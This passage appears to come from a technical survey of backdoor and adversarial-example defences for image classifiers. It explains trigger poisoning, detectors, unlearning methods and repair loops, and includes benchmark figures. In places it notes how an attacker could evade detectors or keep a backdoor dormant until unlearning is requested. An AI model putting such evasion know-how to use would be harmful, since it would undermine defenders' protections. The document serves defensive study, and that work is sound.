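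This makes the linear account plausible for a patch. It doesn't confirm the theorem's assumptions, because Zhang and colleagues measured angles between directions in weight space, whereas the theorem requires the trigger to be perpendicular to the pictures in pixel space. Unlike the patch, some of the 14 attacks in their study had low linearity or low orthogonality, and existing defences were particularly weak against those.

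Adversarial examples of a backdoored model may also resemble triggers that nobody planted. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how a person can construct working triggers by studying a poisoned classifier's adversarial examples. It argues that poisoning creates many effective triggers besides the attacker's own. If so, an adversarial example could share features with triggered images even if its pixels look nothing like the attacker's patch.

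The resemblance is rough but may be close enough to use in defense. Some methods fine-tune a backdoored model on its own adversarial examples with correct labels. A related method, shared adversarial unlearning, selects the adversarial examples that the original and repaired models misclassify in the same way.

### Detectors that look for shared traces

A defender can also plant a backdoor on purpose to catch adversarial examples. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) call such a backdoor a trapdoor in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The trapdoor provides an easy way to fool the network, so an attacker who searches for a small perturbation is likely to find one that uses it. The resulting adversarial example resembles a trapdoored picture in the network's features, as Niu and colleagues note, and a detector can look for that resemblance. The defender knows the trapdoor's features because they planted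 it, which isn't true of an attacker's backdoor. However, a trapdoor only helps if the attack uses it, and an attacker who knows about it could search for perturbations that avoid its features.

Jin and colleagues adapted four existing detectors of adversarial examples to detect triggered pictures. One detector makes many slightly altered copies of the network and counts how often a picture's predicted class changes. Adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary, so their predictions change more often than those of normal pictures. Triggered pictures lie further from it, so this detector must be adjusted to find them. The four adapted detectors detected triggered pictures more accurately than the adversarial examples they were designed to find.

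Other detectors transfer less well. NIC checks whether a network's successive layers point to different classes. It was designed to detect adversarial examples and also catches the Trojan patch. But when Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested their own reimplementation in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, it failed even on BadNets. They suggest that the Trojan patch is a special case because the attacker tunes it to the model, making it similar to an adversarial perturbation. A BadNets patch is chosen without looking at the model.

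Fu and colleagues' own detector, UniGuard, checks each input for both attacks while the model is running. It doesn't need the two attacks to look alike. A triggered or perturbed picture of a dog starts out with roughly the internal representation of a dog and must end up with that of another class, so its path through the layers should be unusual. UniGuard learns what normal paths look like and rejects the rest:

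1. It records the activations of every convolutional layer and compresses each layer's output to 400 numbers. A ResNet-18 yields 18 such lists.
2. It treats the lists as successive moments in a signal and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which summarises the whole path in about 60 numbers.
3. It converts the summary into frequencies with a Fourier transform, which is meant to make small irregularities easier to see.
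4. An anomaly detector, trained only on clean pictures, learns a compact region that contains nearly all of their summaries. It rejects an input that falls outside.

The defender needs access to the model's layers and a small set of clean pictures, but no examples of either attack. Fu and colleagues found that 100 pictures were enough on CIFAR-10. The defender also chooses how many clean inputs the detector may reject by mistake.

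With its false rejection rate set at 1%, UniGuard detected 98.7% to 99.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images across five backdoors, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and one that works only on images from a single source class. On the same backdoored networks, it detected 96.0% to 99.3% of the adversarial examples from seven attacks, including PGD at 8/255. The measured false rejection rate in the backdoor tests was 0.6% to 1.0%.

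These are strong results for a detector trained on neither attack, but even a 1% error rate matters when attacks are rare. If ten inputs in 100,000 are malicious, UniGuard would catch nearly all ten but also reject about 1,000 harmless ones. The adversarial examples came from a standard toolbox, whose attacks are designed to fool the classifier but not to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about UniGuard could try to fool the classifier while also keeping the input's path through the layers close to normal.

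Unlike the training methods in the previous sections, UniGuard detects attacks without changing the classifier, so it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. But if an attack gets past the detector, the classifier is as vulnerable as before.

### A backdoor that adversarial training creates

Adversarial training sometimes produces a failure that looks like a backdoor, even on unpoisoned data. Fast adversarial training saves time by replacing PGD's several steps with a single large one from a random starting point. It often works well for several epochs and then collapses into what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, where the network becomes very accurate against the one-step attack but loses all its resistance to PGD.

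Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the network has learned to read a picture's class from a pattern in the one-step perturbation, much as a backdoored network reads it from a trigger. PGD perturbations lack the pattern, so this shortcut fails on them. Unlike an attacker's trigger, the pattern leads to the correct class, and each class has its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider the failure closest to a weak form of "unlearnable" data, in which every training picture carries a perturbation that distracts the network from the picture's real content.

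They tested this by estimating the pattern during training with a running average of the perturbation directions for each class, and adding a penalty when new perturbations resembled that average. With the penalty, the collapse did not happen. They also tried several backdoor-removal methods, fine-tuning the collapsed network on clean images for one epoch before resuming fast adversarial training. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size.

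| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, one-step attack | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast training, best epoch | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% | 12.6% | – |
| Fast training, final epoch | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| With penalty on class patterns | 73.3% | 44.2% | 34.0% | 14.8% | – |
| Repair: fine-tune all layers | 73.8% | 44.5% | 34.4% | 15.1% | 3 of 3 |
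| Repair: fine-tune early layers only | 78.4% | 77.6% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Repair: reset early layers, then fine-tune all | 72.8% | 44.1% | 34.0% | 15.3% | 3 of 3 |
| With penalty on outlying weights | 74.8% | 46.8% | 36.2% | 15.7% | 3 of 3 |

The collapse raises clean accuracy by 26 points and more than doubles accuracy under the one-step attack, so neither score reveals it.

Backdoor-removal methods can repair the damage, but it is less clear how long the repair lasts. Zhao and colleagues write that the overfitting tends to return after fine-tuning, yet their table lists all three runs as stable when they fine-tuned every layer. With a second fast training method, full fine-tuning was again stable in all three runs. Fine-tuning only the early layers was stable in one run, and resetting those layers and keeping them frozen was also stable in one run.

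It would make sense for the backdoor to return after the repair, because here the training procedure itself supplies the pattern and continues to do so. An ordinary backdoor comes from poisoned data, which a defender can stop using after removing the backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a remedy that acts throughout training. They noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average size for their layer, so they added a penalty that grows exponentially with this distance. If the average size in a layer is 0.01, a weight of 0.03 is two averages away and has a penalty factor of about 0.0003, while a weight of 0.13 is twelve averages away and has a factor of 7.4. The penalty barely affects normal weights but restrains extreme ones. It prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave the highest PGD accuracy in the table, although accuracy under AutoAttack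 was still only 15.7%.

The successful remedies support the backdoor explanation but do not prove it, because several older methods with other rationales, including one that ignores very small gradients, also prevent the collapse in the same experiments. The direct evidence is also mixed. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, which would be unexpected if each class had its own strong trigger. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbation.

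The weight penalty is also less effective against stronger poisoning perturbations. Zhao and colleagues tested it on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data in which all images of a class carry the same perturbation. At a poisoning budget of 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%, about the same as adversarial training, in less than half the time. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6% with the penalty, compared with 86.3% with adversarial training. They explain that a network can learn a strong perturbation directly, without the extreme weights that the penalty is designed to suppress. A conspicuous patch might escape the penalty for the same reason.

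## Unlearning the backdoor and its effect on robustness

Machine unlearning lets a defender use poisoned samples against the backdoor instead of discarding them. It raises the loss on chosen samples, where ordinary training would lower it, until the network no longer links the trigger to the target class. A defender who has found some of the poisoned samples can unlearn them directly, while one who has only the finished model can unlearn adversarial perturbations, which often act like the trigger on a backdoored model. Both approaches can reduce the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to roughly 10% or less, but the studies that introduced them hardly measured robust accuracy.

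### Raising the loss on poisoned samples

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trains a network on an untrusted dataset in two stages. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the ordinary loss ℓ on each picture with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5.

While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss falls below 0.5, the sign of its gradient flips and training raises it. This keeps the loss of clean images near 0.5, but the network learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss falls well below the threshold. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

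For the remaining 80 epochs, the network minimises

(average loss on the other pictures) − (average loss on the isolated pictures).

The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent for the isolated pictures.

Most attacks in the study poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 pictures, of which ABL can isolate at most 500. The network keeps learning the backdoor from the other 4,500. Unlearning can still outweigh this because the objective averages the isolated pictures and the rest separately. Each isolated picture has a weight of 1/500 and every other picture 1/49,500, so the isolated poison has about 11 times the total weight of the remaining poison.

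Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The rise in accuracy probably comes from data augmentation. Li and colleagues used random crops, flips and masked squares for every defence, but trained the undefended networks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors. Augmentation may therefore also explain part of the drop in attack success.

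Whole-image triggers were harder to unlearn. The Blend attack still succeeded 16.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suggest that clean images can contain similar patterns, which makes the poisoned images harder to isolate.

Li and colleagues also compared ABL with simpler uses of the isolated pictures, on BadNets with 20% of the data isolated. Discarding those pictures and fine-tuning every layer on the rest left an attack success rate of 99.1%. Discarding them and retraining from scratch reduced it to 11.2%, with a clean accuracy of 86.0%. ABL's figures were 3.0% and 86.1%, but these match its main result at 1% isolation to the second decimal place. Li and colleagues found that isolating more pictures lowers clean accuracy, so they probably copied the ABL row from the earlier experiment, in which case the methods were compared at different isolation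 rates.

The method tolerates heavy poisoning better than light poisoning. When half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and 1% was isolated, BadNets succeeded 5.0% of the time and three other attacks between 16% and 27%. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, the method hardly weakened BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%. At a poisoning rate of 70%, Blend still succeeded 62.3% of the time.

A defender who receives a finished model has no poisoned pictures to isolate. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) therefore reconstructs the trigger from the model. Its method, BAERASER, trains small generator networks for each class to produce patterns that push a batch of clean pictures into that class. It discards patterns that work on too few pictures and adds the rest to clean pictures. It then updates the model to increase its loss when these triggered pictures are labelled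 with the target class.

### Why unchecked ascent damages the model

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss it raises, −ln p, has no upper limit. Here p is the probability that the network gives to the target class.

Gradient ascent also produces its largest gradients after the network has forgotten the backdoor. The gradient on the target class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. When the backdoor is intact and p = 0.99, the size is only 0.01. Once the network has forgotten the trigger and p = 0.01, it is 0.99. In ordinary training, the same formula helps because the gradient shrinks as the network learns the correct label. In unlearning, the gradient keeps changing weights that the network also uses for clean images, and clean accuracy collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

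Liu and colleagues restrain the ascent with two additions. One is the ordinary loss on a small set of clean pictures, and the other is a penalty on changes to important weights. The full objective is

α · [ L(clean) − L(triggered) ] + β · Σₖ ωₖ |θₖ − θ₀,ₖ|,

where θₖ is a weight, θ₀,ₖ is its value before unlearning, and ωₖ measures how strongly the clean loss responds to it. If one weight affects the clean loss 100 times as much as another, moving it by the same amount costs 100 times as much. The program recalculates ωₖ at every step, so the penalty tightens when unlearning starts to harm clean accuracy.

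The ratio β/α controls the balance. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 3 × 3 triggers:

| β/α | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success rate | Trojan: clean accuracy | Trojan: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.8% | 98.8% | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 77.8% | 2.2% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 79.1% | 7.9% | 71.3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 80.5% | 10.0% | 75.6% | 30.4% |

Unlearning the Trojan patch with almost no penalty lowers clean accuracy by 21 points. A strong penalty prevents more than half of that loss but leaves much more of the backdoor in place. However, Liu and colleagues kept β at 1 and varied α, so a higher ratio of β to α also means weaker ascent, and the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

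On CIFAR-10, BAERASER reduced the attack success rate from 99.3% to 8.2% and clean accuracy from 83.9% to 74.7%, averaged over three attacks and three trigger sizes. The study's claim of less than a 5% drop in accuracy holds only as an average over four datasets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) runs gradient ascent on a few clean images until clean accuracy falls to a set level, then uses the resulting damage to identify suspicious neurons.

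### One perturbation shared by all pictures

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, avoid reconstructing a separate trigger for each class. Their method, I-BAU, starts with a finished model and a small set of n clean pictures, and solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

This unlearning method resembles adversarial training, except that every image receives the same perturbation δ, as it would with a fixed trigger. The inner step searches for one pattern that raises the average loss on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class. The outer step trains the network to ignore that pattern.

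The simplest algorithm alternates between finding a shared perturbation δ and training on it. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. One cause was the existing search method, which adds up perturbations made for individual images, and these can cancel each other out. The other was that the weight update treats δ as fixed. This is justified if δ is the exact worst case, but a short search only approximates it, and the δ it finds depends on the weights.

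I-BAU accounts for this dependence. With H(δ, θ) for the average loss, the gradient it follows is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ.

The first term is the usual gradient with δ held fixed. The second estimates how the loss changes because the worst perturbation shifts along with the weights. The algorithm obtains dδ/dθ from the implicit function theorem,

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ,

and approximates the product with a few steps of an iterative solver. The result is the "implicit hypergradient" of the title.

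A toy example with one weight θ and one pixel perturbed by δ shows the benefit of the correction. Let the loss be H = θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 4. The worst perturbation is δ = 4, and the gradient of the worst-case loss is also 4. Suppose the search stops halfway, at δ = 2. The usual gradient is then 2. Since dδ/dθ = 1 and ∂H/∂δ = 4 − 2 = 2, the second term adds 2, which gives the correct value of 4. The correction is exact because this loss is quadratic. For a deep network it is an approximation, and the evidence for it is empirical.

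Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU with a poisoning rate of 20% and, by default, 5,000 clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, average attack success across seven attacks with a single target class fell from 99.6% to 10.5%, and average clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.8% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.0% because the clean pictures provided extra training data. With only 100 clean pictures, I-BAU reduced the success rate of a Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10 to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

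The CIFAR-10 averages depend on when the repair stops. For each attack, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its clean accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most effective rival defense. That makes the comparison fair, but a defender in practice would not have a rival's accuracy to indicate when to stop.

I-BAU did much worse when Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested it for *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, using BackdoorBench's recommended settings. The input-aware attack still succeeded 63.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. A shared perturbation is a poor model of that attack, which uses a different trigger for each image. But BadNets, which uses a single fixed patch, still succeeded 98.3% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though Wei and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

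### Adversarial examples that fool both models

Wei and colleagues' shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) fits a separate perturbation to each image. Like I-BAU, it starts with a backdoored model and a small clean dataset. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model while repairing a second copy, and looks for adversarial examples that both models assign to the same wrong class.

Removing every adversarial example shared by the original and repaired models would remove the backdoor from every picture on which it used to work, as long as the trigger's changes are within the perturbation budget. Suppose the trigger made the original model classify a picture of a dog as a cat, and still does so after the repair. Both models then make the same mistake on the triggered picture, which makes it a shared adversarial example.

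Wei and colleagues express this as a bound:

backdoor risk ≤ sub-adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk.

Backdoor risk is the attack success rate, and adversarial risk is the share of images for which at least one perturbation within the budget fools the repaired model. Both exclude images from the target class. Sub-adversarial risk counts only shared adversarial examples for images on which the trigger originally worked, and all adversarial examples for the rest.

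In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, the trigger worked on 98 before the repair. After the repair, an attacker can fool the model on 90 of the 100, including the two on which the trigger never worked. Shared adversarial examples exist for only eight of the 98. The sub-adversarial risk is (8 + 2)/100 = 10%, so the trigger can succeed at most 10% of the time, although the adversarial risk is 90%. A defender doesn't know which pictures the trigger worked on, so in practice SAU looks for shared adversarial examples on all the clean pictures.

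Each round has two steps:

1. **Search.** PGD takes five steps to find a perturbation that maximises 0.01 · ½[L(original) + L(repaired)] − JS. The two losses reward fooling the models. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are, so subtracting it rewards agreement. The budget is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51/255.
2. **Unlearning.** If the original model misclassifies the perturbed picture, the program adds −ln(1 − p) to the ordinary loss on the clean picture. Here p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the original model's wrong answer.

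The unlearning loss avoids the main problem with gradient ascent because its update nearly stops once the repaired model no longer predicts the wrong class. The gradient with respect to that class's score has size p, the probability the model assigns to the class, so it falls from 0.99 when p = 0.99 to 0.01 when p = 0.01.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 5% of the training data available as clean pictures, SAU reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 96.9% to 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.4%. With 50 clean pictures, the BadNets attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, but clean accuracy dropped to 67.9%.

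Wei and colleagues also replaced each step with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. They ran this test on Tiny-ImageNet, where the undefended model's clean accuracy was about 56%.

| Search | Loss on perturbed pictures | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success rate | Blend: clean accuracy | Blend: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 50.6% | 0.3% | 51.5% | 0.02% |
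| Shared | Ordinary | 37.2% | 0.3% | 38.4% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.1% | 28.6% | 53.2% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.7% | 2.5% | 46.4% | 38.0% |

The shared search removes the backdoor, and SAU's loss preserves clean accuracy. The last row also shows that adversarial fine-tuning on clean images, which contain no trigger for the network to learn, can weaken a backdoor, whereas Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training on poisoned data strengthened one.

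SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where the warp's largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.348, above the budget of 0.2. It stopped WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172. Wei and colleagues conclude that SAU may fail when a trigger lies outside the budget. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAU removes a white BadNets patch even though the patch changes many pixels by more than 0.2. The bound doesn't cover such a patch, so the success against BadNets is an empirical result.

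### Robust accuracy after unlearning

None of the four studies reports robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 in its main experiments.

| Method | What it unlearns | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate on CIFAR-10 | Evidence on ordinary adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Training pictures with unusually low loss | 83.6% → 84.8% | 97.7% → 7.7% | None in the main experiments |
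| BAERASER | Reconstructed triggers | 83.9% → 74.7% | 99.3% → 8.2% | None |
| I-BAU | One shared perturbation | 85.1% → 83.3% | 99.6% → 10.5% | None in the main experiments |
| SAU | Shared adversarial examples | 91.0% → 90.4% | 96.9% → 2.5% | High adversarial risk at 51/255 |

The networks, attacks and poisoning rates differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

Unlike A-ABL, ABL never trains on adversarial perturbations, so it probably leaves a network about as vulnerable to them as ordinary training does. BAERASER discards perturbations that work on only a few pictures, and Liu and colleagues say their work does not cover defence against adversarial attacks.

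I-BAU is a closer call because it does train on perturbations, and large ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its limit of 10 on the overall size of the perturbation easily includes every change allowed by 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 has a size of at most 1.74. But the perturbation must be the same for all pictures, and for any given budget

max over δ of average L(xᵢ + δ) ≤ average of [ max over δᵢ of L(xᵢ + δᵢ) ].

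In I-BAU's loss, the attacker must use a single pattern for all pictures. The attacker in adversarial training can fit a perturbation to each picture and so can always do at least as well, which means a low I-BAU loss doesn't guarantee a low adversarial training loss.

Removing the trigger may provide little protection, as the linear classifier from the previous section shows. In that example, the backdoor reduced the perturbation needed to turn "dog" into "cat" from 1 unit to 0.71, and perfect unlearning restores it to 1. An attack with a budget of 0.8 then fails, but one with a budget slightly above 1 still succeeds. Perfect unlearning makes a network only as robust as one that never had a backdoor, and an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy near zero.

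Zeng and colleagues' theory is consistent with this. For linear models, they bound the error on new pictures under a shared perturbation, and the bound shrinks as the number of clean pictures grows. They note that the corresponding bound for perturbations fitted to each picture has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of pixel values (√d is about 55 on CIFAR-10). This may help explain why 100 clean pictures can be enough to remove a trigger, and suggests that robust accuracy would require far more.

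SAU fits a perturbation to each picture, but its loss doesn't require the model to classify the perturbed picture correctly. A repaired model can satisfy the loss by changing its prediction for a perturbed picture of a dog from "cat" to "truck". Triggered pictures can also go from one wrong label to another. On a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the BadNets success rate to 0.08%, yet the network classified only 32.8% of triggered pictures correctly. Wei and colleagues call the second figure "robust accuracy", as BackdoorBench does.

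Their learning curves provide the only direct measurement. During SAU's repair, the risk from shared adversarial examples fell along with the attack success rate, while the overall adversarial risk stayed high. They attribute the high overall risk to the perturbation budget of 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255. Even a network with good robust accuracy at 8/255 would probably fail at 51/255, so the curves don't show whether SAU helps against attacks of the usual size.

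*How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning and attacks, describes Niu and colleagues' Progressive Unified Defense (PUD) as combining backdoor unlearning with better adversarial robustness.

### When unlearning fails to remove the poison

Unlearning can fail even against simple poisoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) recount in *Δ-Influence* that when Goel and colleagues (2024) retrained a model after removing a random half of the BadNets samples, the backdoor survived, but removing all the poisoned samples eliminated it. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) found a harder case in Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes faint changes to training images. Existing unlearning algorithms failed even when the defender knew every poisoned sample, and only retraining without those samples worked.

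The first result seems to contradict ABL, which suppressed BadNets after isolating at most a tenth of the poison. The results probably differ because the methods use the samples they find differently. Retraining only deletes them, so the model can still learn the backdoor from the remaining half. ABL trains the model against the link between trigger and target class, so unlearning that link on 500 stickered pictures also counters the other 4,500. Witches' Brew has no shared trigger, so unlearning some of the poisoned pictures may do little to counter the rest.

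Δ-Influence tries to find enough of the poison starting from one test picture affected by the attack, such as a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit sign. Influence functions estimate how much each training picture contributed to that prediction, but on their own they identify poisoned samples poorly in deep networks. Li, Li and colleagues therefore give the test picture a random label, blur it, rotate it or change its colours, and calculate the influences again. The influence of poisoned training pictures consistently falls, while that of clean pictures shows no clear trend.

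The method repeats this with many transformations and flags a training picture only if its influence drops sharply under nearly all of them. For example, if a clean picture has an even chance of a sharp drop under each of ten independent transformations, and the method requires at least nine drops, it would flag the picture about 1% of the time (11/1,024). That rate would still produce more than 500 false alarms in a dataset of 50,000 pictures.

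False alarms matter because they can cause unlearning to remove what the model learned from clean data. Li and colleagues combined several detectors with five unlearning algorithms on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, poisoning between 0.25% and 1% of the pictures in most tests. SCRUB, which uses gradient ascent, worked when the detector was reasonably accurate, but the model lost a lot of accuracy when the detector flagged many clean pictures. Retraining from scratch was much less sensitive to such mistakes. Δ-Influence gave the best unlearning results in all their settings, though it needs the full training set and at least one known victim of the attack.

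Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which the poisoned data includes camouflage samples that keep the backdoor dormant until the attacker asks the model's owner to unlearn those samples.

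## Repairing and hardening a backdoored model in one loop

Unlearning can remove a backdoor, but it probably leaves the network open to ordinary adversarial examples. Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), by Niu and colleagues, tries to fix both problems with one repeated procedure, based on the resemblance between adversarial examples and images containing the backdoor trigger. It fine-tunes a backdoored network on adversarial examples generated against that network, uses the partly repaired network to find poisoned images, and then unlearns those images. PUD extends Adversarial Fine-Tuning and Progressive Backdoor Erasing, two earlier methods by some of the same researchers.

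### Adversarial Fine-Tuning

Adversarial Fine-Tuning (AFT), which Mu and colleagues proposed in 2022, repairs a finished network with a small set of clean pictures, about 5% of the training data in their experiments. It has three stages:

1. Run an untargeted attack on the backdoored network to make one adversarial example from each clean picture.
2. Fine-tune the network on these examples, using the pictures' correct labels.
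3. Optionally, fine-tune it on the clean pictures to recover accuracy.

In a backdoored traffic-sign network, an adversarial example made from a stop sign has features similar to those of a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, but it keeps the correct label, "stop", just as one made from a warning sign keeps the label "warning". Fine-tuning the network on these examples therefore works somewhat like training it on stickered signs with correct labels, which weakens the link between the sticker and the attacker's target label, "speed limit".

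Averaged over five backdoors on CIFAR-10, AFT reduced the attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 88.7% to 86.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images reduced attack success to 14.5% and clean accuracy to 86.1%, so the adversarial examples mainly remove the backdoor behavior that remains after ordinary fine-tuning. The optional third stage raised clean accuracy by almost three percentage points and attack success by only 0.3 points.

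These results may be too favourable, because Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't do. Wei and colleagues tested a very similar repair as a baseline for shared adversarial unlearning. On Tiny-ImageNet, the repair left the Blend attack with a success rate of 38.0%, whereas Mu and colleagues reported 4.2% for AFT. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Mu and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels to suit a pretrained network.

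A defender without clean images can run the first two stages on the poisoned training data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this reduced the average success rate of three attacks to 4.1%. With 10% poisoned, the average was 20.2%, and clean accuracy was only about 70%.

With heavy poisoning, the backdoor's success rate fell quickly at first, then climbed as fine-tuning continued. The network probably relearns the backdoor because a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" keeps both its sticker and its false label after adversarial perturbation. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training on poisoned data can strengthen a patch backdoor. Mu and colleagues suggest stopping early, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the backdoor's success rate, so can't tell when to stop.

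### Using the repaired network to clean the data

Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE, 2023) deals with the remaining poison by alternating between repairing the network and cleaning the data. Each round fine-tunes the network on adversarial examples and then on unperturbed images, then selects a cleaner set of images for the next round.

PBE selects images by comparing the original backdoored network's predictions with the repaired network's. The two should agree on a clean stop sign. If the repair succeeded, they disagree on a stickered stop sign, which the backdoored network classifies as "speed limit" and the repaired network classifies as "stop".

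This works even if the repair is incomplete. Suppose a sample of 5,000 pictures contains 500 poisoned ones, and the first repair reduces attack success to 20%. The two networks then disagree on about 400 of the poisoned pictures. Removing those would leave 100 poisoned pictures among 4,600, or about 2%, and AFT works much better at that rate. However, a network with a clean accuracy of 70% also misclassifies about 1,350 of the 4,500 clean pictures, so disagreement alone is a poor sign of poisoning in the first round. PBE therefore starts with only the 10% to 20% of pictures on which the networks agree most, and later raises the share to 70%.

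PBE was only partly successful against BadNets. When it was run without clean data, Mu and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 11.30%. PBE also needs the training data to refill its clean set, and someone who downloads a finished model may not have that data.

### The five steps of PUD

PUD starts with a backdoored network with weights θ′ and a small extra dataset that may contain poisoned images. In their repair experiments, Niu and colleagues used a random 10% of the training data as this extra dataset. Before the first round, PUD filters the dataset with SPECTRE, a 2021 method by Hayase, Kong and colleagues that uses robust statistics to find outlier images.

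Each round then has five steps. The network being repaired is the "student", with weights θ. The "teacher" is a network whose weights η are a running average of the student's past weights.

1. **Adversarial fine-tuning.** For each picture x with label y, the program finds a perturbation r within the budget that maximises L(θ, x + r, y). It then updates the student to minimise L(θ, x + r, y) + ‖f(x + r; θ) − f(x + r; η)‖², where f is the network's output. The second term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's.
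2. **Clean fine-tuning.** The program fine-tunes the student on the unperturbed pictures to recover clean accuracy.
3. **Averaging.** It updates the teacher with η ← αη + (1 − α)θ. The value of α is 0.99 for the first few steps, so that the teacher forgets poor early students, and 0.999 afterwards.
4. **Filtering.** It ranks the pictures by how well the original network and the teacher agree, removes those with the least agreement, and applies SPECTRE to the rest.
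5. **Unlearning.** It uses gradient ascent on the removed pictures to weaken the backdoor further.

After the last round, the program returns the teacher. Averaging weights often improves adversarial robustness. One explanation, cited by Niu and colleagues, is that averaging finds flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights have less effect.

The values of α make sense only if the averaging happens often. At α = 0.99, an old student's influence halves about every 69 updates, and at 0.999 about every 693. The published algorithm shows one update per round, so if the teacher started as the backdoored network, that network would still make up 82% of the teacher after 20 rounds (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The program probably updates the teacher after every training step, as is usual in the method Niu and colleagues took these values from.

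The agreement score in the fourth step is the cosine similarity between the two networks' logits, the raw class scores that they produce before converting them into probabilities:

C(x) = ⟨a(x; θ′), a(x; η)⟩ / ( |a(x; θ′)| · |a(x; η)| ).

Here a(x; θ′) and a(x; η) are the lists of logits from the original network and the teacher. A score near 1 means that the networks rank the classes in much the same way. Take two invented training pictures, both labelled "speed limit", with logits for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning":

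| Picture | Backdoored network | Teacher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speed-limit sign | (1, 9, 2) | (2, 8, 1) | 0.99 |
| Stickered stop sign | (2, 9, 1) | (8, 2, 1) | 0.45 |

The program would remove the stickered stop sign first.

The unlearning step uses BAERASER's objective, including its penalty on changes to important weights, but applies it to the removed pictures instead of reconstructed triggers. It leaves out the term for clean pictures, although fine-tuning in the next round can repair some of the damage. The printed formula calculates each weight's importance from the poisoned pictures, which would protect the weights that the backdoor uses. BAERASER calculates it from clean pictures, so this may be a notation error.

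A defender who has clean images doesn't need the filtering or unlearning. For this case, Niu and colleagues reduce PUD to AFT and run the first two steps only once. This also drops the later rounds, which are supposed to provide most of the adversarial robustness.

### How repair turns into adversarial training

In every round, the first step looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most and trains the network to classify the perturbed input correctly, as adversarial training does. As the network's weaknesses change, so do the perturbations that the attack finds.

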